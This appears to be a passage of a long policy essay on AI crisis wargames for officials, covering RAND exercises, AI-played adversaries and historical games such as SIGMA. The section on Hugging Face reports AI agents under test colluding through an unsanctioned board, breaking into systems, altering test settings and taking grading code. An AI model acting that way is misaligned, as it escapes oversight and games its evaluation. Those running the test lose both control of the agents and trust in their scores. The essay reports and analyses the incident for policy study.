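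Disclosure is the easiest answer. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* links to a full list of its funders and states that they have no influence over its findings. A minister's staff can check the list for conflicts of interest, but a funder can affect which games exist without influencing the findings of any of them. The AI Futures Project goes further by offering critics $100 for finding an error in its published forecast, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important point and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The project decides who has earned the money, so a government that wanted an independent check would need to hire its own sceptic. Ideally, the sceptic and the original designer would each write a version of the scenario, and the same officials would play both.

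### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

Until recently, designers had to invent any incident in which AI agents escaped control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

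On 19 July, five agents also used the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

In 2025, Smith and colleagues published the results of Robot Insurgency, a RAND scenario about uncontrolled AI agents. At the time, an official could have called the premise science fiction. Since July 2026, it has been much harder to argue that large numbers of agents would never cooperate in ways their makers had not authorised.

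But the incident supports only some of what AI scenarios assume. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and trying to find out how a test is scored is very different from seeking power over people. The players in Washington concluded that an AI could survive a worldwide shutdown, but the break-in doesn't show that either. A designer who cites Hugging Face as proof of that ending will lose the trust of officials who know the details.

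Scenario writers would do better to start from what happened and change one thing at a time. In the first version, the agents break into a group of hospitals instead of Hugging Face. In the second, the company takes four days to notice. In the third, the company is foreign and refuses to share its records. Officials can accept or reject each change separately, and the facilitator can see which change first leaves them without a plan. Officials may end up preparing only for another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, so at least one version should involve a different kind of failure, such as a model that gives thousands of companies the same bad financial advice.

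The incident may also make ministers more willing to play. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If a court agrees, ministers will find it difficult to claim that nobody could have expected the next incident.

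### AI systems as players and adjudicators

A designer can also give an AI system a role in the game or let it judge the moves. Designers often run short of time during play and find it hard to repeat a game, and the AI could help with both problems.

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) describes open-ended wargames, in which players state their moves in ordinary language and adjudicators propose what happens. A human game master has to improvise these outcomes, while a language model can produce them in seconds. The model can also play every role in the same crisis hundreds of times overnight, but these runs are much less informative than hundreds of games with different people. If the model is wrongly biased toward having China always back down, the same mistake will probably appear in most of the runs, and the large number of runs will make the result look more certain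 than it is.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested an AI as an opponent. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played their own countries, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform escorted by warships had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. The game's five turns covered about a day of the crisis.

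The institute gave the AI a set of Russian priorities and a weight for each institution, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime. The AI also had to count the danger of escalation against each option, measured as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Events could change the weights slightly. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. Every turn, the AI had to produce a single national decision.

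The AI put the attachés under pressure. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then disagreed about whether to keep up the pressure or hold back to avoid losing the public argument. They and a group of outside experts on Russia found the AI's mix of legal claims, deniable action and limited force realistic.

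The reviewers were less convinced by the AI's character. The experts found it too logical and measured for the Kremlin. It never made a nuclear threat, never contacted another leader privately and never overreacted. Some players thought it kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that seemed to serve no Russian aim.

Wolfe traces much of this to the instructions. The penalty for escalation encouraged caution, and the institute had described Russia's institutions in detail but not how Putin makes decisions. As with the rules of Intelligence Rising, the designers' assumptions shaped the result. ChatGPT 4.0 was also an old model by November 2025. A newer one would probably play more skilfully, but it would still follow an instruction to avoid escalation.

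Wolfe concludes that the AI was good at creating the kind of difficult choices a human team would. But no human team played Russia for comparison, so we can't conclude this from the game. A fairer test would have human experts play Russia in some sessions and an AI in others, with judges who didn't know which was playing.

*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models simulating their teams responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' broad response was similar to the experts', but individual actions differed significantly, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. When the models wrote out a discussion between team members, the simulated members agreed with each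 other far too easily.

Those models are also several generations old. They were sometimes too aggressive, while the AI in the George Mason game was too cautious. The direction of the bias depends on the model and its instructions, so a minister can't apply the same correction every time. Both studies found that the AI had trouble representing an individual leader's temperament, which may matter most in a crisis.

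Leaders will want to know why an opponent made a move, but the George Mason players had trouble finding out. The AI's two or three sentences of explanation each turn mostly described what the move achieved. Wolfe recommends making the AI list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. This would help the facilitator spot bad reasoning, though an AI can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

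A game about AI policy adds a conflict of interest. If ministers are deciding whether to block a company's new model, that company's existing model should not judge the outcome. Even if the model is fair, the losing side can say that it wasn't. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company may also be able to read the ministers' moves. A government can avoid these problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers and using it only with staff, who can play the scenario many times to look for surprising results. When ministers take part, people should play the opponents and judge the moves.

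## Running AI exercises with officials

RAND has run far more games about advanced AI than the groups behind Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures exercise. Its Infinite Potential series uses the Day After method. By October 2025 the series had reached 52 sessions and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That is 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND now says it has run hundreds of sessions. The number of sessions matters less than who played when a minister is deciding whether to trust the results.

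### Two turns of Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups played through the same simulated crisis over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Players don't have to prepare. An expert briefs them and answers questions, and they then discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend a response to the president.

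In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible.

The players wanted to know that first, since it determined whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. Meanwhile, they looked for steps that would help in either case, such as strengthening the defences around military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. This matters for a real cabinet, whose ministers will know very little in the first hours of an attack.

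The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four also wanted China's help and thought a private channel to Beijing should already exist.

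One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that a government would need to organise its response. Players in two groups argued among themselves about what to ask of the public, without reaching agreement. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Some of these results come from the way RAND designed the game. The scenario hid the attacker's identity, so it is not surprising that the players asked for it. RAND's notetakers also listen in particular for capabilities the players lack and for playbooks, which are plans agreed in advance that set out who does what, and record them even when the players only imply them. Every session is therefore likely to produce a list of things the government should acquire, but a player's wish for something is not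 evidence that it would help. Smith and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to let future players trace the attack quickly and see whether they handle the crisis better.

### Who filled the 50 places

RAND published an unusually clear account of who played in the four runs:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
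| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, or 66%. Government staff filled 20% and principals 14%.

Even the 14% figure may overstate how senior the participants were. RAND counts current and former principals together and doesn't say how many were still in office. It also seems to use "principal" loosely, since the highest former post it mentions is deputy secretary, the second-in-command of a department. Most of the serving officials were civil servants, though some political appointees and military officers also played. So the figures don't show that any serving cabinet member took part.

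They also don't show how willing principals are to play, because we would need to know how many RAND invited and how many refused. The team began with people whose current or last office dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect and people whom other invitees recommended. It also included officials who had shown an interest in AI even if their jobs didn't involve it. Officials who considered AGI a fantasy were less likely to be invited, and probably less likely to accept.

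The table shows that 33 of the 39 players in the first three runs were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. Anything that came up in all four runs therefore came up among the officials too, so we can't dismiss it as a preoccupation of think-tank researchers. These shared points include the need to identify the attacker, the fear of further attacks, the wish to shut down particular systems and the need for China's help. But the point about compromised telephones came up in only one run, and RAND doesn't say which.

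Eleven people is still a very small group, and two hours gives each of them less than 11 minutes to speak, even before subtracting time for the briefings. RAND could learn more from its existing data by comparing the officials' run with the others. If the officials were slower to use force, for example, that would be a reason not to rely on analysts as stand-ins.

### What players keep asking for

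RAND's later reports cover many more games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games, and RAND has also published findings from 26 games on themes that include loss of technical control. Some games may be counted in both totals, because both sets include the Business and Civil Society scenario. RAND reports on another 17 games that took place in Europe or used European scenarios.

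The later reports don't show a clear rise in the players' rank. The players in the economic games included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* lists former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that 119 people took part in ten exercises, including senior government officials, but the report's summary doesn't give the number of senior officials.

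The clearest recurring request is for a government that can check what AI companies tell it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game that begins with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks for government support. The players had to judge technical claims about the Chinese programme and technical claims from the company, and could not verify either. Players in the economic games also wanted the government to test advanced models itself instead of relying on the companies' reports.

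Two Moonshots also revealed a disagreement that more information might not settle. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about AI's danger to humanity were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. A minister could use this result in a real argument about chip exports, where two colleagues who seem to disagree about trade may really disagree about how dangerous AI is.

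Some findings would be useful even if the forecasts behind the games were wrong. In Viral Uplift, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural disease. In Societal Warfare, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, and the campaign ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players noticed that state and local officials might have to respond first, without a clear channel to the federal government. RAND mentions no state officials among the players, so inviting a governor's staff would be an obvious improvement.

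Agreement across the games is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of games, because RAND wrote the scenarios, used the same method and had its notetakers focus on the same kinds of need. RAND also used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the economic games, and researchers then reviewed the combined notes.

### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Serving officials also took part in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. If nobody attended twice, 45 to 60 officials took part in total, several times as many as in the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

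In the scenario, criminals are using a powerful AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it, which gives ministers some power over the company but also a reason not to use it. Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and accepting the political and economic damage from turning against a national asset.

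The officials also struggled to decide whether they were in a crisis. Criminals attack computer networks every day, and there may be no single moment when a rise in attacks becomes a national emergency. Estonia's defence minister complained in 2017, after the EU's cyber exercise for ministers, that governments had no agreed scale for judging an attack. Nine years later, officials in three European countries spent part of their game on the same problem.

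In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT but has few safety constraints. The government can no longer solve its problem by pressuring one company, because criminals can download the new model and run it themselves. This turn is useful because it shows which parts of a plan depend on a company's cooperation.

The table below applies the same test to the officials' priorities. The first two columns follow Shamir and colleagues, and the last is a judgement about how much each measure would help after the open-weight release.

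| What officials wanted | What went wrong without it | Value after the open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | They debated what they were facing instead of responding | High |
| Systematic reviews of cyber defences | Agencies didn't know which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first | High |
| Independent experts who can test AI | The government had to rely on the developer's account | High, because testers can download the model |
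| Advice for the organisations most at risk | Broad warnings and silence were both less useful than specific, practical information | High |
| International arrangements that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow for the crisis | Moderate, because no agreement can recall the model |
| A regular flow of information from developers | The government knew only what the developer chose to share | Low, unless the new developer cooperates |

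Officials thought governments could use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. This might work with FlowGPT's maker, but a foreign company that gives its model away may not want either. A government that can fund only one of these measures should probably choose the review of its defences, which would also help against criminals who don't use AI.

The players disagreed about how to protect vital systems. Some proposed restricting access to the model, and others proposed simulating attacks to find the weak points. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They discussed using the crisis to obtain money and political support for lasting improvements. Oliver Letwin's experience with British flood defences suggests this is realistic, provided officials have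 their proposals ready.

These sessions are the best published evidence of what AI games can reveal to a government. Senior officials know which agency would do what, so we should take them seriously when they report that nobody has assessed how exposed the country's systems are. Their reluctance to act against the national company is harder to interpret, because they were standing in for ministers, who would also have to consider their promises to voters.

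The organisers also had views of their own. The UK AI Security Institute exists to evaluate AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion that governments need to do so. RAND's American players reached the same conclusion, but RAND designed those games too. There are other good reasons to test models independently, so a minister needn't rely on the games alone to justify it.

### Canada's day of scenarios

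Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

The event was closer to a structured discussion than a strategic game. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how groups discussed five possible states of AI in 2030. In the mildest, progress has stalled. In the others, AI comes close to human ability, several actors control superintelligent systems, one actor controls the only such system, or nobody can control the AI. The organisers sent participants a background paper beforehand; RAND's games don't require one.

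The stalled scenario was useful because it let officials who doubt forecasts of superintelligence take part without accepting one. Participants still had many concerns. One argued that even without better technology, "adoption will entirely change the national security landscape". For example, many organisations might depend on the same few AI systems, so one failure could harm them all. Participants also feared that security services would adapt too slowly.

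The group that considered near-human AI proposed licences for developing and using it, and an incident-reporting system like aviation's. In a scenario where private companies control superintelligence, some participants expected governments to try to take it over once they understood its strategic importance. One participant suggested that machines might become so much more capable than people that questions about human government would no longer matter, which gives a prime minister much less to act on than the proposal for incident reports.

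Readers can't easily tell what the officials themselves believed, because the event followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it. The main findings also combine the discussion with published research. One recommendation is to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The source of that recommendation would matter a great deal, but readers can't tell whether it was an intelligence chief or a campaigning academic.

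Still, a prime minister's department had publicly backed a day of discussion about superintelligence, and in 2022 officials at Jake Sullivan's White House meetings had played out American and Chinese moves. Senior staff in both countries therefore had a way to brief their leader, although neither case shows that the leader took part.

### Members of Congress and a former taoiseach

In July 2026, members and staff of two US House committees played a wargame at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The players included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Michael Guest and Eli Crane and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

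The game's scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise around Taiwan. American officials couldn't tell whether China was trying to intimidate the island, blockade it or invade. Hackers, probably Chinese, then attacked the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed meant to keep access for later. The members had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving troops would deter China or make matters worse. In the final attack, the hackers tried to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions.

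CSIS simulated the Chinese attacks with an AI agent trained on public information about American and Chinese cyber strategy, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). Afterwards, McCaul singled out this part of the game and wondered whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. He also wanted to explore including cyber weapons in American arms sales abroad.

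The organisers handled publicity well. They gave reporters a summary of the scenario and let them hear McCaul's opening remarks, then asked them to leave so that the players could speak freely. The committees got news coverage that didn't include any member's bad decisions.

But the players learned more about defending against AI than about governing it. The members didn't have to decide whether an American company could release a model, or who should test it. McCaul said before play began that China was three to five months behind in AI, and the committee's statement later that week quoted him as saying that China was "no longer months behind". A fictional crisis can't show how far behind China is, so any change of view needs to be based on intelligence or tests of Chinese models.

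Leo Varadkar, prime minister of Ireland from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024, appears to be the most senior politician publicly known to have played an AI game. In November 2026, he played the British prime minister at Chatham House, a think tank in London, according to The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar plays British prime minister in ‘fun and interesting’ cyberattack simulation* (2026). The scenario was a disaster involving AI or a cyberattack. He led a group of politicians while people from different sectors discussed what to decide, what to ask and what to tell the public.

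Varadkar told the newspaper that the game was "fun and interesting". Chatham House had not published its report when the article appeared on 27 November, so it was too early to judge what the players had learned. Because an Irish politician played the British leader, the game didn't reveal what the real leader would do, but this also means we can't learn much from it about how that leader would behave.

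### Whether a sitting leader has played

As of early December 2026, no public account describes a sitting head of government or a full cabinet playing a game about AI policy. EU defence ministers played a cyber exercise in 2017, but it wasn't about AI. Estonia's cabinet regularly rehearses crises, but the known subjects are military threats and energy. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors have agreed to hold future exercises on AI cyberattacks, according to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*.

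EU leaders made time to hear about AI at a summit in Dublin in November 2026. The speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral and wants Europe to keep building advanced models. According to a *Politico* report summarized by Romania's Antena 3, the discussion swung between the threat to humanity and the economic benefits. The leaders soon moved on to Ukraine and who should represent the EU in peace talks. Latvia's prime minister had said on arrival that there were much more important things to discuss.

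The summit was a missed opportunity for a short game like the one in The Hague. The leaders were already in one room and had just heard two experts with very different priorities. Twenty minutes of anonymous voting on a simple AI crisis would have required each leader to take a position, and the hosts would have learned how many governments knew whom to call in such a crisis. The game might not have changed anyone's mind, and a leader impatient to discuss Ukraine might have resented it.

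A leader may have played an AI game in secret. The public learned only long afterwards that Caspar Weinberger had taken part in Proud Prophet, and a government would have similar reasons to hide a game about a Chinese AI attack. Secrecy is less likely to explain the lack of known games on subjects such as jobs or the regulation of companies, where a government might want credit for preparing. AI games for sitting leaders are probably rare or don't yet exist.

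### What players valued and what they did afterwards

Organisers have published far more about what players wanted than about whether players found the game worthwhile. The reports by RAND and its European partners list missing plans and capabilities, which is useful to other governments. But an official can ask for a new testing agency during a game and still think a two-page memo would have led to the same request. Organisers would learn more by giving players a short anonymous survey that includes a question about whether they would spend another two hours playing.

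Public praise from participants is weak evidence that an exercise was useful. Companies have good reason to be polite about a government event, especially in the government's own announcement. After the American exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, CISA issued a press release with many compliments from companies that had taken part. OpenAI's head of security said that such collaborations helped the company develop AI safely, and the head of the security company HiddenLayer called such simulations "an invaluable training ground".

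Here too, a senior official's attendance doesn't necessarily mean that the official played. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, gave the opening remarks, but CISA doesn't describe her as a player. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the defence and justice departments also took part, along with 13 named companies.

CISA was writing a playbook for AI security incidents and used the exercise to develop it, with a second exercise planned for later that year. Having a use for the results in advance is better than running a game and then looking for someone who wants the findings. However, CISA had decided to write the playbook before the exercise, so its publication alone wouldn't show that the exercise had changed anything. We would need to compare drafts from before and after the exercise.

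The clearest published case of a game about AI leading to action is a US Army tabletop exercise that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted for about 15 chief executives in September 2025. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) credits the exercise with launching Project ARIA, which supplies AI models to units in the field and uses AI in budgeting and supply chains.

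The Army held a second exercise in April 2026, in which a simulated enemy used AI to attack the Army's networks faster than people could respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the Army's cyber command, took 19 points to consider from the exercise. The Army planned to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

Unlike a think tank or a group of former officials, Driscoll had the authority and money to act on the players' suggestions, which probably explains much of the speed. But he also wanted the Army to adopt AI quickly, and many of the executives sold AI. When the host and guests of an exercise all favour the same policy, the exercise may only provide an occasion to announce it. Starting a project that companies welcome is also easier than imposing a safety test that they oppose, so the Army's example is weak evidence about whether a game would lead a government to restrict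 AI.

The congressional wargame has not publicly led to any comparable action. The committee's statement mentions McCaul's ideas but no bill, hearing or spending resulting from them. Even if a bill on cyber weapons appeared next year, it would be hard to attribute it to the game, because Anthropic had shown committee members its Mythos model in May and other companies had briefed them. Asking McCaul's staff where the idea came from would provide better evidence than the bill's timing.

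Shamir and colleagues also don't report any decision by the German, Dutch or French government that followed from their exercises. They published in July 2026, and five months is a short time to create a testing body or negotiate an international agreement. A crisis threshold should take less time, since it needs only a written rule and the consent of the departments involved. If none of the three governments has one by the summer of 2027, the officials who asked for it have probably failed to persuade their ministers.

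## Carrying the results into decisions

A game usually ends with a list of things somebody ought to do. For an item on that list to become policy, four things normally have to happen:

1. Someone with the authority to act sees the result.
2. The result bears on a decision that is still open.
3. A named person takes responsibility for the follow-up.
4. Money, a law or a binding order follows.

Suppose a game shows that nobody in government can order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model. If the technology minister hears this while an AI bill is still in draft, the minister can tell a particular official to write that power into the bill before parliament passes it. If the minister hears it a month after the vote, the change may have to wait years for the next bill.

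Even when all four things happen, the game may not have caused the change. Lawyers might have noticed the same gap, or an accident might have forced the government to act, so we also need to ask what the government would have done without the game. American cases are the easiest to check because the government has declassified files from the 1960s and investigated several later disasters.

### The SIGMA games and the bombing of North Vietnam

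In early 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's administration was losing faith that South Vietnam could defeat the communist Viet Cong insurgents. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam. He expected its leader, Ho Chi Minh, to restrain the insurgents rather than lose the country's new industry. The Pentagon tested this idea in SIGMA, a series of ten games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion with historians.

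The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April with three teams of about 15 players, according to the catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. According to a history published by the CIA, most players were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, or civilians of similar rank. When the American team bombed the North, the North sent more troops into the South. By the end, the United States could either expand the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility.

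In September the Pentagon tested the idea again with much more senior players, including General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Bombing failed again in the game. The game's president, played by an officer, sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and Johnson actually sent one on 8 March. Officials who were planning the war were predicting their own government's behaviour, so this match is less impressive than it looks. The players also correctly predicted North Vietnam's response, which was harder.

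Harold Ford, a CIA officer who played in April and later wrote the agency's history, found in the files only one significant high-level reaction to that game. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Ball apparently got no answer. In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Ford adds that he and another CIA player sent their own critique to the agency's director, John McCone, and that he knew of no reaction to it. Ford was well placed to observe this, but he may be inclined to stress that nobody listened because his own warning went unheeded.

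It is unclear whether the president heard the results. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that they went beyond Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. But the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that Robert Johnson, a former State Department official, thought the president had probably read them. Robert Johnson had led a separate study of bombing, however, and the newspaper treats the game as part of it. Ford dates the study's report to 19 March 1964, before either of that year's SIGMA games, so the president could have read the study without hearing about the games.

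Schneider and Ganz also write that the games reduced McCone's confidence in bombing. The CIA's history makes this doubtful for the April game, since in late May McCone argued that air attacks might be conclusive and wanted them to be heavy. He attended only one session in September, and a former assistant recalled that he hated wargames and went because other senior officials would be there.

The games more plausibly influenced Ball. On 5 October 1964 he sent Rusk, McNamara and Bundy a long memorandum whose options included a political settlement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In an interview published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, Ball said that McNamara treated it "like a poisonous snake". Ball did not press to show it to the president during the election campaign. Yet even his dissent may not have depended on SIGMA. He had served on the survey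 that found limited effects from the Allied bombing of Germany, and his memorandum drew on Robert Johnson's study.

### Why SIGMA made so little difference

The games came too late. On 17 March 1964, three weeks before the April game, the president had ordered preparations that would let the United States start bombing at 30 days' notice. According to Ford, officials at a White House meeting on 7 September agreed that air attacks were inevitable. In the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*, an aide suggests mid-September for the second game and Bundy agrees to play. The decision was still formally open, but most of the people making it were no longer considering whether to bomb and were already planning how to do it.

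In 1965 the timing was even worse. On 21 and 22 July, Johnson held the main meetings on sending large numbers of troops, and he announced the decision on 28 July. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates that summer's game to 26–30 July. Organisers had planned to brief senior officials for a few hours but were given 30 minutes. The game's director complained in the final report that it had received too little priority to be useful.

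Mark Moyar, a historian on the Hoover panel, said that Johnson wanted to keep Vietnam out of the newspapers until after the November 1964 election. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the panel, suspects that the games helped him do this by keeping the military busy. She cited a later remark by William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and a senior State Department official, that the planning that spring had been an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act. Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, so his remark doesn't show that anyone ordered a game to delay a decision.

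Players who disliked the results criticized the games. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said the April game was rigged. McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. Some of the criticism had merit. Moyar pointed out that the games mostly tested gradual bombing, while the Joint Chiefs wanted a sudden, heavy attack. The Chiefs could therefore accept that gradual bombing would fail and still believe in their own plan.

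SIGMA also tested only one of the beliefs behind the policy. The administration feared that if South Vietnam fell, most of Southeast Asia would follow. The CIA's senior analysts rejected this "domino" theory in June 1964, with a possible exception for Cambodia, but the government had already adopted it as policy. Moyar argued that Johnson expected a long and bloody war and chose it because he thought leaving would be worse. If Moyar was right, Johnson would have learned little from a game showing that the war would be long and bloody. A game about what would happen in Thailand or Indonesia after an American withdrawal might have been more useful.

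The games did not supply an alternative either. Robert Johnson admitted that the State Department study could not suggest any other strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Officials who believe they must act will often choose an option that failed in a game over doing nothing.

Publicity would not have solved these problems. Schneider and Ganz compare SIGMA with recent games about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which members of Congress have played and major newspapers have covered. The games repeatedly indicated that the United States would run short of munitions, but as of September 2024 the government had not increased its stocks.

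### What Weinberger learned from Proud Prophet

In Proud Prophet, the 1983 game about war with the Soviet Union, the people with authority made the decisions themselves. Schelling proposed the game to Defense Secretary Weinberger in November 1981. Weinberger agreed but wanted to keep his part secret, because players who knew might behave differently, or the news might leak to Moscow. He and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, played through stand-ins, according to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. Phillip Karber, an analyst who advised Weinberger, represented him.

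The American team followed NATO's existing plans. When its defences in Germany began to give way, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear shells. He expected limited strikes to persuade the Soviet team to stop, but it struck back. The teams could explain their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other.

Paul Bracken, who kept a record of the game, writes that the game led Weinberger and Vessey to discard several ideas. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as an enemy attack is detected. If Bracken is right, this was one of the most important games ever held. But the public parts of the after-action report leave out the findings and their practical implications. War Room relies mainly on Bracken, an interview with Karber and a newspaper article. Bracken and Karber know more about the game than almost anyone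 else, but both worked on it and have some interest in its reputation.

One way to check the claim that Proud Prophet changed nuclear strategy is to compare the government's nuclear guidance before and after the game. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that in March 1982 Weinberger signed guidance that embraced preparing for a long nuclear war. In May, Reagan endorsed the same aim in a directive. If the game changed strategy, later guidance should have abandoned or weakened this aim, and historians should be able to find a memo that gives the game as a reason.

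Some of the public evidence suggests that the game did not have a large effect. NATO's strategy of flexible response, which had led the players step by step to general nuclear war, remained official policy until after the Cold War. Reagan was already cautious about nuclear war before the game, having said in April 1982 that such a war could not be won and must never be fought. The game probably changed how Weinberger and Vessey thought about a crisis, since they had watched their own orders lead to half a billion simulated deaths. But no published documents support the claim that it changed American nuclear strategy.

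### Warnings about smallpox, a hurricane and influenza

Four exercises on civil emergencies preceded real disasters or threats, so critics often cite them as proof that the government knew what was coming.

| Exercise | Who took part | What it showed | Who heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Mostly former senior officials | Too little smallpox vaccine; poor coordination between federal and state governments | Congress, from former senator Sam Nunn | A large vaccine order in November 2001 |
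| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | Federal, state and local emergency planners | A storm could flood New Orleans and strand many of its people | Emergency agencies | Plans that were unfinished when Katrina struck |
| Transition exercise, January 2017 | Outgoing Obama officials and incoming Trump officials | An influenza pandemic would need a fast, unified response | Future cabinet members, who were in the room | No well-documented change |
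| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | Federal agencies and 12 states | Confusion over who was in charge; too little money and equipment | Health and emergency officials | An order on influenza vaccines in September 2019 |

The government ordered more smallpox vaccine after Dark Winter, but the anthrax attacks of 2001 would very probably have led it to do so without the exercise. It had already ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine in September 2000, nine months before Dark Winter. It ordered another 155 million in November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people. Dark Winter may have helped by giving officials a vivid account of what a shortage would mean, but at most this made the second order larger or faster.

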